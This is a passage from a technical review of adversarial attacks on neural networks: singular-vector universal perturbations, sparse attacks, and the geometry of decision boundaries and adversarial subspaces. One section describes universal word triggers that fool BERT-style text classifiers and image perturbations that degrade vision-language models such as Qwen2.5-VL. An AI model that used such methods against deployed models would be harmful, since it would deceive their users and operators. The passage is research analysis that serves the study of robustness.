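The maximum can be hard to find. ‖Av‖_q is convex in v, so it is largest at a corner of the cube of allowed perturbations, where every entry is +1 or −1. For a 224-by-224 image, the cube has 2^150,528 corners. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, list the known cases. For p = ∞, the problem is NP-hard when q is 1 or 2. When q is ∞, the best v is the sign pattern of the row of A with the largest sum of absolute values.

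Khrulkov and Oseledets use an iterative method that David Boyd published in 1974. Write ψ_r(x) = sign(x)|x|^(r−1), applied to each entry of a vector, and define p′ by 1/p + 1/p′ = 1. Each iteration replaces v with ψ_p′(Aᵀψ_q(Av)) and rescales it to length 1. For p = ∞, p′ is 1 and ψ₁ keeps only the sign of each entry, so an iteration has four steps:

1. Compute y = Av, the change in every unit of the layer.
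2. Raise each entry of y to the power q − 1 and keep its sign, which gives w. For q = 10 this is the ninth power, so the most disturbed units dominate.
3. Compute g = Aᵀw. Up to a constant factor, g is the gradient of ‖Av‖_q^q with respect to v.
4. Replace v with sign(g), the corner of the cube that has the largest inner product with g.

An iteration can never lower the objective. A convex function lies on or above its tangent plane, and sign(g) is the highest point of that plane over the cube, so the value at the new corner is at least as high as the value at the old v. If the batch is one image and the "layer" is the loss itself, A has a single row and the method returns the sign of the gradient, which is FGSM. (The paper gives p = 1 for this special case, but it requires p = ∞.)

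As an example, take two pixels and two units, with q = 10 and

A = [3 −1; 1 2],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Start from v = (1, 0). Then Av = (3, 1), the ninth powers are (19,683, 1), and Aᵀw = (59,050, −19,681), so the new v is (1, −1). In the second iteration Av = (4, −1), the ninth powers are (262,144, −1), and Aᵀw = (786,431, −262,146). The signs are again (1, −1), so the method has converged, with a singular value just above 4. The ordinary top singular vector of this matrix is about (0.98, −0.19), which hardly uses the second pixel. Under an L-infinity budget, using it fully costs nothing.

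Starting from (1, 1) gives a worse result. Here Av = (2, 3) and Aᵀw = (21219, 38854). Both entries of Aᵀw are positive, so v stays at (1, 1) and the method stops at a value of about 3.01. The power method therefore guarantees only a local maximum, which may depend on the starting point.

### Products without the matrix

For 64 images and the first pooling layer of VGG-19, A has 802,816 rows per image and 150,528 columns, for a total of 7.7 trillion entries, or about 30 terabytes. The power method uses only the products Av and Aᵀw, not the individual entries of A, and deep learning software can compute both products with the automatic differentiation used for training.

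For one image, Jᵀw is the gradient of w·f(x) with respect to x, with w held fixed, and one backward pass through the network computes it. Computing Jv takes a second differentiation. Since (Jᵀw)·v equals w·(Jv), it is linear in w, and its gradient with respect to w is Jv. For a batch, the program concatenates the images' vectors Jv and sums their vectors Jᵀw.

On one Nvidia Tesla K80 graphics card, each iteration took about 0.06 seconds per image, so 30 iterations on 32 images took around a minute. Drawing a fresh batch for every iteration made almost no difference to the fooling rate.

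### Fooling rates from 64 images

Khrulkov and Oseledets computed all their main perturbations from the same 64 images and tested them on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with an L-infinity budget of 10. The table gives the results for four layers of each network. The layer names come from the software they used.

| Network | Layer | Singular value | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | block2_pool | 1,166 | 52% |
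| VGG-16 | block3_conv1 | 2,200 | 39% |
| VGG-16 | block3_conv2 | 3,147 | 50% |
| VGG-16 | block3_conv3 | 6,283 | 50% |
| VGG-19 | block2_pool | 785 | 60% |
| VGG-19 | block3_conv1 | 1,275 | 33% |
| VGG-19 | block3_conv2 | 1,601 | 50% |
| VGG-19 | block3_conv3 | 3,064 | 52% |
| ResNet50 | conv1 | 60 | 44% |
| ResNet50 | res3c_branch2a | 19 | 35% |
| ResNet50 | bn5a_branch2c | 139 | 34% |
| ResNet50 | activation_8 | 16 | 34% |

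Layers near the input tended to work best. On VGG-19, 16 images gave a fooling rate of 56%, and with q = 5 the rate levelled off at about 63%. The 2016 iterative algorithm reached only about 20% with 128 images, after ten minutes on the same hardware. Khrulkov and Oseledets estimate that it would need about 3,000 images to reach 60%.

The singular vector method needs fewer images, but its advantage is smaller than these numbers make it look. The 64 images don't include those an attacker would need to test candidate layers and find the best one. The iterative algorithm is also a weak baseline when images are scarce. In the 2025 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, it fooled AlexNet on 49% of images after fitting on 500, while their gradient method reached 96% with the same number.

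The perturbations transferred well between the three networks. The one made for VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet50 on 47%, more than those networks' own perturbations did (52% and 44%). Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that all three networks detect edges in their early layers and that an edge-like pattern disrupts this in any of them. The perturbations do resemble published images that strongly activate edge detectors in GoogLeNet. But the method did not find the directions to which VGG-16 and ResNet50 are most vulnerable, since the VGG-19 perturbation was more effective on both.

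*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) later reported less favourable results. It tested many attacks on a standard ResNet50 and on seven networks of the same design that had learned from unlabelled images. The singular-vector attack lowered the standard network's accuracy from 76% to 64%, while the iterative algorithm lowered it to 14%. The singular-vector attack lowered the accuracy of the other seven by 6 to 9 percentage points. It also lowered the accuracy of four vision transformers to exactly 0.10% each. A network that gives every image the same one of 1,000 labels would get this score, and four identical results look more like a numerical failure than a successful attack.

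### What a singular value measures

Khrulkov and Oseledets proposed the largest singular value as a measure of a network's robustness. Their table gives little support for this when comparing layers of the same network. The singular value for block3_conv3 of VGG-16 is more than five times that for block2_pool, yet the perturbation computed from block3_conv3 fools slightly fewer images. One reason is that singular values depend on the scale of a layer's activations. A change of 100 in a layer whose activations are around 1,000 may matter less than a change of 1 in a layer whose activations are around 5.

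Comparisons between networks have the same weakness. ResNet50 has much smaller singular values than the VGG networks and a lower best fooling rate, which fits the proposal. The paper also describes VGG-19's singular values as generally larger than VGG-16's, which would fit VGG-19's higher fooling rate. But VGG-19's values are smaller in all four layers of the table.

The measure works better for comparing one network design under different kinds of training. Roth and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with a penalty on the top singular value of the Jacobian at each training image. Khrulkov and Oseledets had suggested a similar defence but not tried it. The resulting networks were about as robust as networks trained on adversarial examples, and both methods greatly reduced the Jacobian's singular values. A penalty on the singular values of the weight matrices, which is computed without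 using the images, had almost no effect on robustness or on the Jacobian's singular values.

Roth and colleagues also proved that a gradient attack on one image can carry out the same computation as the power method. This holds when the attack maximises the q-norm of the change in the class scores, takes very large steps, and has a budget small enough for the network to be exactly linear within it. In their experiments, perturbations from gradient attacks aligned most closely with the top singular vectors of the Jacobian. The singular vectors are therefore related to the collected perturbations of the previous section, at least for one image at a time and small budgets.

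### What the objective leaves out

The objective depends only on the size of the change in a layer, not on its direction. A pattern that strengthens the evidence for the correct class scores the same as one that weakens it if the changes are equal in size, and v and −v always score the same. The computation also doesn't use decision boundaries, so one image may cross a nearby boundary while another, whose layer changes by the same amount, keeps its label.

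The linear approximation is also less reliable at the usual perturbation size. A perturbation that changes every pixel value by 10 has about 8% of the L2 length of an average image, which is about thirty times the average distance that DeepFool found between an image and CaffeNet's nearest decision boundary. When Roth and colleagues compared networks with their linear approximations at growing distances from an image, ordinary networks, which are easier to attack, departed from linearity at much smaller distances than robustly trained ones.

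Removing the approximation does not obviously help, though. Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, compared singular vectors with gradient ascent on the actual change in a layer. Gradient ascent fooled fewer images on eight of nine networks, for example 20% against 36% on ResNet152. The setup gave the singular vectors an advantage, because they were tested on the best layer found in a search, while gradient ascent used layers chosen for a different attack. Still, the result is similar to that of Choi and Farnia, whose PCA approximation beat gradient ascent on the exact problem.

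The method gives a limited description of the perturbation set. Each run returns one pattern for one layer, and (p,q)-singular vectors, unlike ordinary singular vectors, don't form a basis of perpendicular directions. Other layers give visibly different patterns, and Khrulkov and Oseledets did not test whether combinations of these patterns also fool the network.

### Changing only a few pixels

Kuvshinova and colleagues mainly study a sparse version of the attack, which changes at most k pixels. It adds one operation after step 3 of the power method, which keeps the k entries of g with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero. Step 4 then takes the signs of the remaining entries. Among vectors with at most k nonzero entries, each between −1 and 1, the result has the largest possible inner product with g. Cutting to k entries at once makes the method converge poorly, so the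 algorithm starts with more and reduces the number gradually. It can also select whole patches of 4 by 4 or 8 by 8 pixels.

Kuvshinova and colleagues computed each perturbation from 256 images and used another 5,000 to choose the layer, q and the patch size. The sparse attack changed 5% of the pixels. The dense attack, the original method, changed every pixel by up to 10/255.

| Network | Dense | Sparse |
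|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 34% | 89% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 34% | 37% |
| EfficientNetB3 | 13% | 15% |
| InceptionV3 | 28% | 85% |
| ResNet101 | 50% | 95% |
| ResNet152 | 36% | 95% |
| Wide ResNet101 | 36% | 94% |
| DeiT | 31% | 43% |
| ViT | 26% | 53% |

The sparse and dense attacks have very different budgets. The sparse attack can change a pixel by the full range from black to white, so its perturbations are visible as scattered dots. By a rough estimate, their L2 norm is also two to three times that of the dense ones. A fairer comparison is the fraction of pixels the sparse attack needs to match the dense one, which ranged from 0.27% on ResNet152 to 0.56% on InceptionV3. With that few pixels changed, the sparse perturbation's L2 norm is probably at most slightly larger than the dense one's, so large changes to a few pixels are at least about as efficient by that measure.

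DeiT and ViT are vision transformers, which cut an image into fixed patches before processing it. The sparse perturbation for ViT forms a nearly regular grid along the borders of these patches, so it seems to reflect this feature of the architecture. The best value of q for the sparse attack was 1 on all nine networks. For the dense attack it varied between 1 and 5, which contradicts the earlier finding on VGG-19 that fooling rates rise with q up to about 5.

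Sparse perturbations transferred very well to some networks. The one computed on ViT fooled ResNet101 on 98% of images, more than the one computed on ResNet101 itself. Perturbations from the eight other networks fooled ViT on 17% to 58% of images, and none fooled EfficientNetB3 on more than 15%. Kuvshinova and colleagues did not test randomly placed dots of the same number and strength. Some networks may handle any noise of this kind badly, which would make the high rates weaker evidence about the singular vectors.

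A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, is an obvious defence against isolated dots. With a 3-by-3 window, the filter cut the fooling rate on EfficientNetB0 from 37% to 17%, but the rate on DenseNet161 stayed above 90%. Wider windows blurred the images enough that the blurring itself caused errors.

### Language and vision-language models

*Layerwise universal adversarial attack on NLP models* (Tsymboi, Malaev et al., 2023) applied the method to three transformer text classifiers, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. The universal perturbation is a trigger, a few words placed in front of every input. Because words are discrete, the attack treats each position in the trigger as a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary. It seeks the mixture that most changes a hidden layer, again using a linear approximation and measuring the change in the q-norm.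 Because this objective is convex, the algorithm can maximise its tangent plane, as in the power method, and the solution is a single word for each position.

With triggers of up to six tokens (words or parts of words), the average fooling rate was 43%, the same as for an earlier attack on the model's output. When transferred to other models, the new triggers had a higher fooling rate than the earlier attack's in 14 of 18 combinations of source model, target model and task, and the average across all 18 was 9.3 percentage points higher. The best layers to attack were usually near the output, unlike in image classifiers. Tsymboi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a language model for a task mainly changes its upper layers, and that the biases a trigger exploits are therefore in those layers. The search for a layer and q took about 325 GPU-hours, compared with 5 for the earlier attack.

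*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) attacks models that take both images and text, using the singular vectors of their weight matrices instead of those of the Jacobian from pixels to a layer. The attack perturbs the image so that the input to a chosen matrix lines up with its bottom singular vectors, the directions it shrinks most. This is meant to make the model lose information about the image.

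They attacked Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3, with a separate perturbation for each of 100 images and an L-infinity budget of at most 0.005. They measured the similarity between the model's descriptions of each image before and after the attack. On Qwen2.5-VL, the similarity score fell 8% to 20% lower than under the strongest competing attack, but on Gemma 3 the extra drop was at most 0.8%. In a comparison on Qwen2.5-VL, bottom singular vectors worked much better than top ones.

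This doesn't contradict Khrulkov and Oseledets, who look for the direction that a network amplifies most, because the two attacks use singular vectors to choose different things. Khrulkov and Oseledets choose the perturbation itself, and one that the network shrank would have little effect. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues choose where the whole internal representation of the image should end up. To move it there with a tiny change in the pixels, their attack still needs a perturbation that the earlier layers amplify.

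## How many dimensions adversarial perturbations occupy

Singular vectors make good attacks because a few directions cause a disproportionate share of the damage. It is hard to say how few, partly because papers use the word "dimension" for at least three different quantities.

For a single image x, "dimension" may mean the number of mutually perpendicular perturbations within the budget that all fool the classifier on x. This count grows with the budget. It differs from the strict dimension of the solid region S(x), which equals the number of pixel values in the image.

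For perturbations collected from many images, the dimension may mean the number of directions needed to span them exactly or approximate them to a chosen accuracy. Singular values and principal components measure this number.

The intrinsic dimension of a curved set is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1, because an angle locates any point, but it spans a plane. The gap can be much larger. The curve

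(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 50t, sin 50t)

also needs only the one coordinate t, yet it varies equally along 100 axes, so PCA finds 100 components of equal importance. Perturbations could behave in the same way. Two numbers describe how far a fixed texture has slid across an image, but the shifted copies can be nearly perpendicular and span thousands of dimensions.

*Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) summarises an estimator of intrinsic dimension that divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. On an m-dimensional surface, this ratio exceeds t for a fraction t^(−m) of the points, so it exceeds 2 for half the points on a curve (m = 1) but for only about one in 1,000 on a ten-dimensional surface. The estimate is the value of m that best fits the observed ratios.

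Salvatore and colleagues warn that this estimate is too low unless the sample grows exponentially with the dimension. The following figures are for sets of inputs, not sets of perturbations. For CIFAR-10 photographs of one class, the estimate was about 20, twice the participation ratio, which discounts directions with little variance. For the inputs that an ordinary network confidently assigns to a class, the estimate was at least 500 and the participation ratio was about 3,060. For the most robust networks, the estimate was about 150 and the ratio about 250.

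### Boundary normals from many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the span of CaffeNet's perturbations across many images. For each validation image, they computed an approximately minimal perturbation r(x), scaled it to length 1 and made it a column of a matrix N. Each column is normal (perpendicular) to the decision boundary near one image. A linear classifier with two classes has a single flat boundary, so all its normals would be parallel and N would have rank 1. The singular values of CaffeNet's N decayed quickly, while those of a matrix of random unit vectors decayed slowly.

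To check that the leading directions matter, they drew a random vector of L2 length 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors. It fooled nearly 38% of the images they had not used to compute those vectors, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole space and 85% for the optimised universal perturbation.

A rough calculation suggests that the gap between 38% and 85% need not mean that the subspace misses most of the normals, because the signs of the optimised perturbation's components can be chosen, while those of a random vector are left to chance. The paper's estimates imply that most images lie about 50 from their nearest boundary. If the 100-dimensional span contained every normal, a random vector of length 2,000 would typically have a component of 2,000/√100 = 200 along each one, four times the distance needed. The main obstacle would then be the sign, since half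 of all random vectors point away from any given boundary. With one flat boundary per image, the fooling rate would be about 40%. The close match to 38% is partly luck, because the same calculation predicts that random vectors from the whole space would fool almost no images, not 10%.

The experiment has a weak control. A random vector from the whole space looks like white noise, while combinations of singular vectors probably have larger-scale structure. A network may be more sensitive to such structure whether or not the structure matches the normals. A random vector from some other structured 100-dimensional space, such as the leading principal components of photographs, would have been a better control. The paper did test the sum of the image-specific perturbations, which fooled far fewer images than the universal perturbation at comparable lengths.

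### Perpendicular directions for one image

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted directions for a single image. Their method, the gradient aligned adversarial subspace, relies on a fact about flat boundaries. Suppose that the boundary lies at distance D from the image, in the direction of the loss gradient g. A perturbation of length ε crosses it if the cosine of its angle with g is at least D/ε. For a set of perpendicular directions, the squared cosines with g add up to at most 1, so at most (ε/D)² of them can cross. One can reach this limit by choosing k perpendicular directions that all make the same angle with g, each with cosine 1/√k. The maximum is therefore

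k = (ε/D)², rounded down,

or the number of pixel values if that is smaller. (Tramèr and colleagues state the result in terms of a required increase in the loss, but print the ratio upside down when they apply it.)

With a budget ten times the distance to the boundary, 100 perpendicular directions fool even a two-class linear classifier, whose normals across all images span only one dimension. For CaffeNet, a budget of 2,000 and a distance of 50 would allow about 1,600 directions. A single image can therefore have many adversarial directions even when the normals across images span very few dimensions and the boundary is simple.

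Real boundaries are not flat, so Tramèr and colleagues built the directions for several values of the required loss increase and kept the set with the most successes. They attacked networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, using an L2 budget of 5 on a 0–1 pixel scale. They also tried optimising within the region where the network is exactly linear and, separately, using second derivatives of the loss. The table gives averages per image.

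| Networks | Method | Directions that fool the source | Directions that also fool the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Gradient aligned | 44.3 | 24.9 |
| Fully connected | Exactly linear region | 2.6 | 0.45 |
| Fully connected | Second derivatives | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| Convolutional | Gradient aligned | 15.2 | 2.2 |

Tramèr and colleagues then drew random perturbations of length 5 from the space that the directions span. These perturbations fooled the fully connected source network in 99% of cases and the target in 89%. For the convolutional networks, the rates were 80% and 63%. They conclude that the perturbations fill a continuous region with many dimensions, and that the regions of different models overlap.

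The sampling results are weaker evidence for this than they seem. If the random combinations used both positive and negative weights, most would fail to cross a flat boundary, because their components along g would partly cancel or point the wrong way. With k at its maximum, only about one in six would cross. Rates of 80% to 99% are easier to explain if the weights were all positive. But a random positive combination of these directions is close to the gradient, typically with a cosine of 0.8 or more for any k. This would also explain why the combinations transferred nearly as often as the plain gradient attack, which had transfer rates of 94% and 69%. If so, the samples mostly repeat one known attack, and they explore a cone around the gradient rather than a linear subspace, which would also include the opposite directions.

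*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) adapts the construction to L-infinity budgets. It builds k perpendicular patterns of +1 and −1, each with a cosine similarity of 1/√k to the signs of the gradient. With 16 patterns, each one has the same sign as the FGSM perturbation at only 62.5% of the pixels.

### Searching for the nearest boundary again and again

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found another problem with the 2017 count. Tramèr and colleagues clipped perturbed images to the valid pixel range before giving them to the network, and clipping changes a perturbation's direction. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the construction on 100 MNIST images, no pair of clipped perturbations was exactly perpendicular. The method may therefore have counted similar perturbations as separate directions, though this doesn't prove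 that the count was too high, because vectors can be independent without being perpendicular.

Their own method puts the pixel range and the right angles into the search as constraints. For an image x, it works as follows:

1. Find a perturbation δ₁ that changes the label, keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, and is as short as possible. The optimiser minimises 1/L(x + δ) + κ‖δ‖, where L is the classification loss and a binary search sets the weight κ.
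2. Repeat the search for δ₂, with the added constraint that it must be perpendicular to δ₁.
3. Continue, making each new perturbation perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

The search is greedy and may miss shorter perturbations, so the lengths it finds are upper bounds on the distance to the boundary. Paiton and colleagues applied it to 100 CIFAR-10 test images and two architectures, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70-16. They tested each architecture with ordinary training and with adversarial training, which adds perturbed images to the training data. For every image, the search reached the limit they had set of 50 directions.

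These 50 directions are stronger evidence than the 44 from 2017, because a flat boundary cannot produce them. The first perturbation points straight at the nearest boundary, and if that boundary is flat, no direction perpendicular to the perturbation crosses it. A linear classifier with ten classes has more boundaries, but their normals span only nine dimensions, so the search would end after nine directions, apart from the effect of the pixel limits. Finding 50 means the boundaries bend enough to come close to the image in many other directions.

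The table gives accuracy under perturbations of a fixed length in the first, second, fifth or tenth direction. Without perturbation, the ordinary network's accuracy is 95% and the adversarially trained network's is 91%.

| Training | L2 length | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 5 | Direction 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 51% | 63% | 79% | 84% |
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 2% | 5% | 8% | 10% |
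| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 0.25 | 80% | 89% | 91% | 91% |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 65% | 84% | 87% | 87% |
| Adversarial | 1 | 36% | 55% | 65% | 74% |
| Adversarial | 2 | 3% | 5% | 14% | 17% |

Interpolating between these lengths gives a median distance to the ordinary network's boundary of about 0.11 in the first direction and 0.17 in the tenth. For the adversarially trained network, the distances are about 0.8 and 1.5. Adversarial training moves the boundary roughly eight times farther away, but in both networks the distance in the tenth direction is less than twice that in the first. The defence seems to push the boundary back in all of these directions without removing any of them. However, the perturbations become visible at about the 20th direction for the adversarially trained network, and only beyond the 50th for the ordinary one.

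Paiton and colleagues also measured the distance to the boundary in directions between the axes, by searching along 100 random combinations of the axes for each image. The average distance grew more slowly than the number of dimensions, and most of the growth came in the first few dimensions. The distance varied less between directions for the adversarially trained network. However, these averages include only boundary points within the valid pixel range, which excludes up to 60% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one. The excluded points are probably farther away, so the evidence that the boundary is close is stronger along the 50 axes than between them.

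To measure curvature, they used networks with smooth activation functions and computed how sharply the boundary bends in each direction at a given point. The boundary bent more within the spaces found by the search than in random subspaces, and adversarial training flattened it. They criticise earlier curvature formulas for failing on spheres, where every curvature should be 1 divided by the radius. The errors they report for a 2016 formula by Poole and colleagues are exactly what would result from including one extra zero among the curvatures, for the direction perpendicular to the surface. That error hardly matters in CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions.

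The MNIST results were less uniform than the paper suggests when it calls them largely consistent. The search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the images. At a length of 2, the first direction cut the ordinary network's accuracy to 2%, but the tenth left it at 94%. On CIFAR-10, at the length where the first direction also cut accuracy to 2%, the tenth cut it to 10%. Most pixels in MNIST digits are at the limits of the valid range, which restricts the search. The number of dangerous directions therefore depends heavily on the dataset. The main results come from images of 32 by 32 pixels and two related convolutional architectures.

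### Perturbations as low-rank matrices

Several recent papers call adversarial perturbations "low-rank" in a sense unrelated to these counts. They treat each colour channel of one perturbation as a matrix whose rows are the rows of pixels, and examine that matrix's rank or singular values.

*Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack* (Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco, 2024) modifies projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated gradient steps while staying within the perturbation budget. The modified attack limits the rank of each channel of the perturbation by writing it as the product of two thin matrices. At 10% of full rank and the same L2 length, it reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet to 1.7%, while standard PGD reduced it to 0.3%. An adversarially trained network kept 46% accuracy under the low-rank attack and 40% under the standard one.

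Restricting a perturbation of a 224-by-224 image to 10% of full rank, or rank 22, still leaves about 28,000 free numbers across the three channels. Low rank in each perturbation also doesn't limit the dimension of the space that many perturbations span together. For example, perturbations that each change a single pixel value have rank 1, but together they span the entire image space.

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, extended the measurements to newer architectures, including EfficientNet and a vision transformer, and used them as the basis for a query-based attack. They compared the singular values of 1,000 images before and after an attack. About 70% of the relative changes were close to zero on ImageNet, and about 80% on a dataset of bird photographs. They read this as evidence that the perturbations are low-rank, but small changes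 in an image's singular values don't establish that. For example, adding the full-rank matrix [0 0.1; 0.1 0] to [10 0; 0 1] changes the singular values by only about 0.001, because it mostly rotates the singular vectors.

In a more direct test, they kept only the top 20% of each perturbation's singular values, and the median L2 length rose by only 7%, from 2.27 to 2.44. Truncation alone can only shorten a perturbation, so the truncated perturbations presumably had to be enlarged to fool the network again.

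Liu and colleagues also argue that for a classifier with C classes, every gradient step lies in a space of at most C dimensions, because it combines the gradients of C class scores. This is correct for one step from one point, but those gradients change as the image changes. The bound does not apply to the perturbations of many images taken together, or to the rank of a perturbation viewed as a matrix. The whole set can span far more than C dimensions, as in the ten-class networks with 50 perpendicular directions per image.

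### What a decaying spectrum reveals

When the collected perturbations are unit vectors u₁, …, uₙ, the participation ratio of their squared singular values, without centring, has a simple form:

participation ratio = 1 / (average of (uᵢ·uⱼ)² over all pairs i, j),

where the pairs include each vector with itself. A quickly decaying spectrum, like CaffeNet's or those that Kamath and colleagues plotted for CIFAR-10, therefore means that perturbations for different images align with one another far more than chance would allow. This is real information about the classifier, because it means that boundaries near unrelated images have similar orientations. The squares discard the signs, however.

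The number of images also limits the measured dimension. Perturbations from 64 images span at most 64 dimensions, whatever the network. In 150,528 dimensions, 1,000 random vectors have a participation ratio of about 993, so only a value well below the number of images indicates shared structure.

The participation ratio can also be low when much of the perturbations' squared length is spread over many directions. Suppose that each perturbation has half of its squared length along one shared direction and the other half spread evenly over 10,000 others. The ratio is then about 4, but this does not mean that removing a few directions from every image would stop the attacks. If the boundaries are flat and a defender removes the shared direction, an attacker can still use the rest of each normal, and needs a perturbation only √2, or about 1.4, times as long.

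The matrix of normals also includes only the direction to the nearest boundary for each image. The CIFAR-10 results of Paiton and colleagues show that further directions, such as the second or tenth, can be almost as dangerous. If the matrix included 50 directions for each image, its spectrum might decay much more slowly, even for the same network.

*The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) applied PCA to the changes that perturbations cause in hidden layers and found that a small share of the components accounted for most of the variance. This result does not bound the dimension of the perturbations themselves, because many different pixel patterns can cause the same change in a hidden layer.

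Liu and Canu (2025), in *The data-driven transferable adversarial space*, learned a set of directions whose combinations, after a nonlinear projection, reproduce the perturbations for a whole dataset. They report that the space learned from an ordinary network is a subset of the one learned from a robust network. So although perturbations of a given length fool a robust network in fewer directions around each image, it may take more directions to describe the perturbations that fool it across the dataset.

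## Why a few directions are enough to fool a classifier

For a linear classifier with two classes, the shortest perturbations for all images lie along the same line, so one direction fools the classifier on every image if the attacker can choose its sign. With L classes, the normals to the boundaries span at most L − 1 dimensions. For an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes, that is at most 999 of the 150,528 input dimensions.

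The decision boundary of a deep network is curved, so the normals near different images need not lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Any overlap between them is a property of the trained network. Curvature can also let an image cross the boundary by moving at right angles to the nearest normal, which is impossible when a single boundary is flat. One explanation of why a few directions are enough to fool a classifier relies on normals shared across images, and another relies on shared curvature.

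### Random and learned subspaces

Suppose an attacker can only use perturbations from a subspace V, and the boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance D. The attacker does best by moving along the projection of the boundary's unit normal onto V. If this projection has length α, each unit of movement brings the image only α closer to the boundary, so reaching the boundary takes a perturbation of length D/α.

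The unit normal's projection onto a random k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space has length α ≈ √(k/d). Because the subspace is random, each of its k perpendicular directions accounts for 1/d of the normal's squared length on average, and together they account for k/d. For ImageNet, 1,505 random dimensions are 1% of the total 150,528. The projection is then about a tenth as long as the normal, so the perturbation budget must grow about tenfold.

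In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved this for linear classifiers. With 1,000 classes and 1,505 dimensions, their bounds put the required length between 9.2 and 11.0 times the shortest perturbation, with at least 98% probability. They then tested deep networks on 1,000 images, drawing a new random subspace for each. At 1% of the dimensions, VGG-F and VGG-19 needed perturbations only 1.04 times as long as √(d/k) predicts.

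The proof covers curved boundaries only if they are very flat. For a random subspace with 1% of the input's dimensions, the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least 500 times the distance from the image to the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues looked at two-dimensional slices of the boundary but did not measure this curvature. Their results may match the formula well only because random subspaces contain little of the few directions along which the boundary bends sharply.

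The tenfold figure also depends on the norm. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) attacked a ResNet50 on 10,000 ImageNet images, changing only k randomly selected pixel values out of d. The success rate depended almost entirely on ε√(k/d) under an L2 budget ε, and on ε·k/d under an L-infinity budget. The linear argument behind FGSM explains the difference, because under an L-infinity budget the change in the score grows in proportion to k. An attacker limited to 1% of the pixel values therefore needs an L-infinity budget a hundred times larger to succeed as often.

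An attacker who chooses the subspace using the network does much better. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) took 100 CIFAR-10 training images and found the directions in which the boundary bends most near each one. They then selected the top 200 singular vectors of these directions. A random vector keeps 0.25 of its length when projected onto the span of these 200 vectors, as √(200/3,072) predicts. Adversarial perturbations kept 0.64 on LeNet, a small convolutional network, and 0.60 on NiN, another network.

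If the decision boundary is flat, a projection of 0.64 means that a perturbation restricted to the subspace must be about 1.6 times the minimum length to cross the boundary, compared with four times for 200 random directions. A random subspace would need about 1,260 dimensions to give the same projection. The difference between two natural images had a projection of only about 0.1, so these networks are most sensitive in directions that contribute little to the differences between images.

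### When the boundary bends towards the image

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, compared a flat model of the boundary with a curved one. To simplify the formulas, they assumed that every image lies at distance 1 from its nearest boundary.

The flat model assumes that an m-dimensional subspace contains nearly all of every normal. If it contains them completely, some vector v of length at most

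√(e·m)/δ

changes the label of all but a share δ of the images when the attacker adds either v or −v. The proof draws v at random from the subspace. For m = 100 and δ = 0.1, the length is about 165. The budget of 2,000 in the 2016 experiments was only about 40 times the typical distance to CaffeNet's boundary, so the flat model does not account for universal perturbations that small. It also leaves the sign open.

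A curved boundary can avoid both problems. Suppose an image is at distance 1 from the boundary and moves at right angles to the normal. If the boundary is a circle of radius 50 with the image inside it, the image crosses after a distance of √(2·50 − 1), or about 10. The distance is the same in the opposite direction, so the sign no longer matters. Curvature is positive when the boundary bends towards the image, as here, and negative when it bends away.

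The curved model assumes an m-dimensional subspace in which most directions have positive curvature for nearly every image. More precisely, for all but a share q of these directions, the part of the image's region in the plane of the direction and the normal lies inside a disk of radius 1/(2κ). (This makes κ half the usual curvature, because the paper's quadratic approximation omits a factor of ½.) Some fixed vector of length at most

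√(2 ln(2/δ)/m)/κ + 1/√κ

then changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ − q of the images. The second term is the distance to the boundary at right angles to the normal. The first allows for random vectors that lean away from the boundary.

With a radius of 50, κ is 0.01, and for m = 100 and δ = 0.1 the length is about 34. Enlarging the subspace reduces this length, because random vectors in a larger space are more nearly perpendicular to any given normal. In the flat model, however, a larger subspace requires a longer perturbation.

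To look for such a subspace, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained LeNet on CIFAR-10 and found the point on the decision boundary nearest to each of 100 training images. At each point they computed the matrix of second derivatives of the difference between the two class scores, restricted to directions along the boundary. They averaged these matrices and kept the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. For 1,000 new images, the average curvature in random directions within this subspace was positive as long as they kept only a few eigenvectors.

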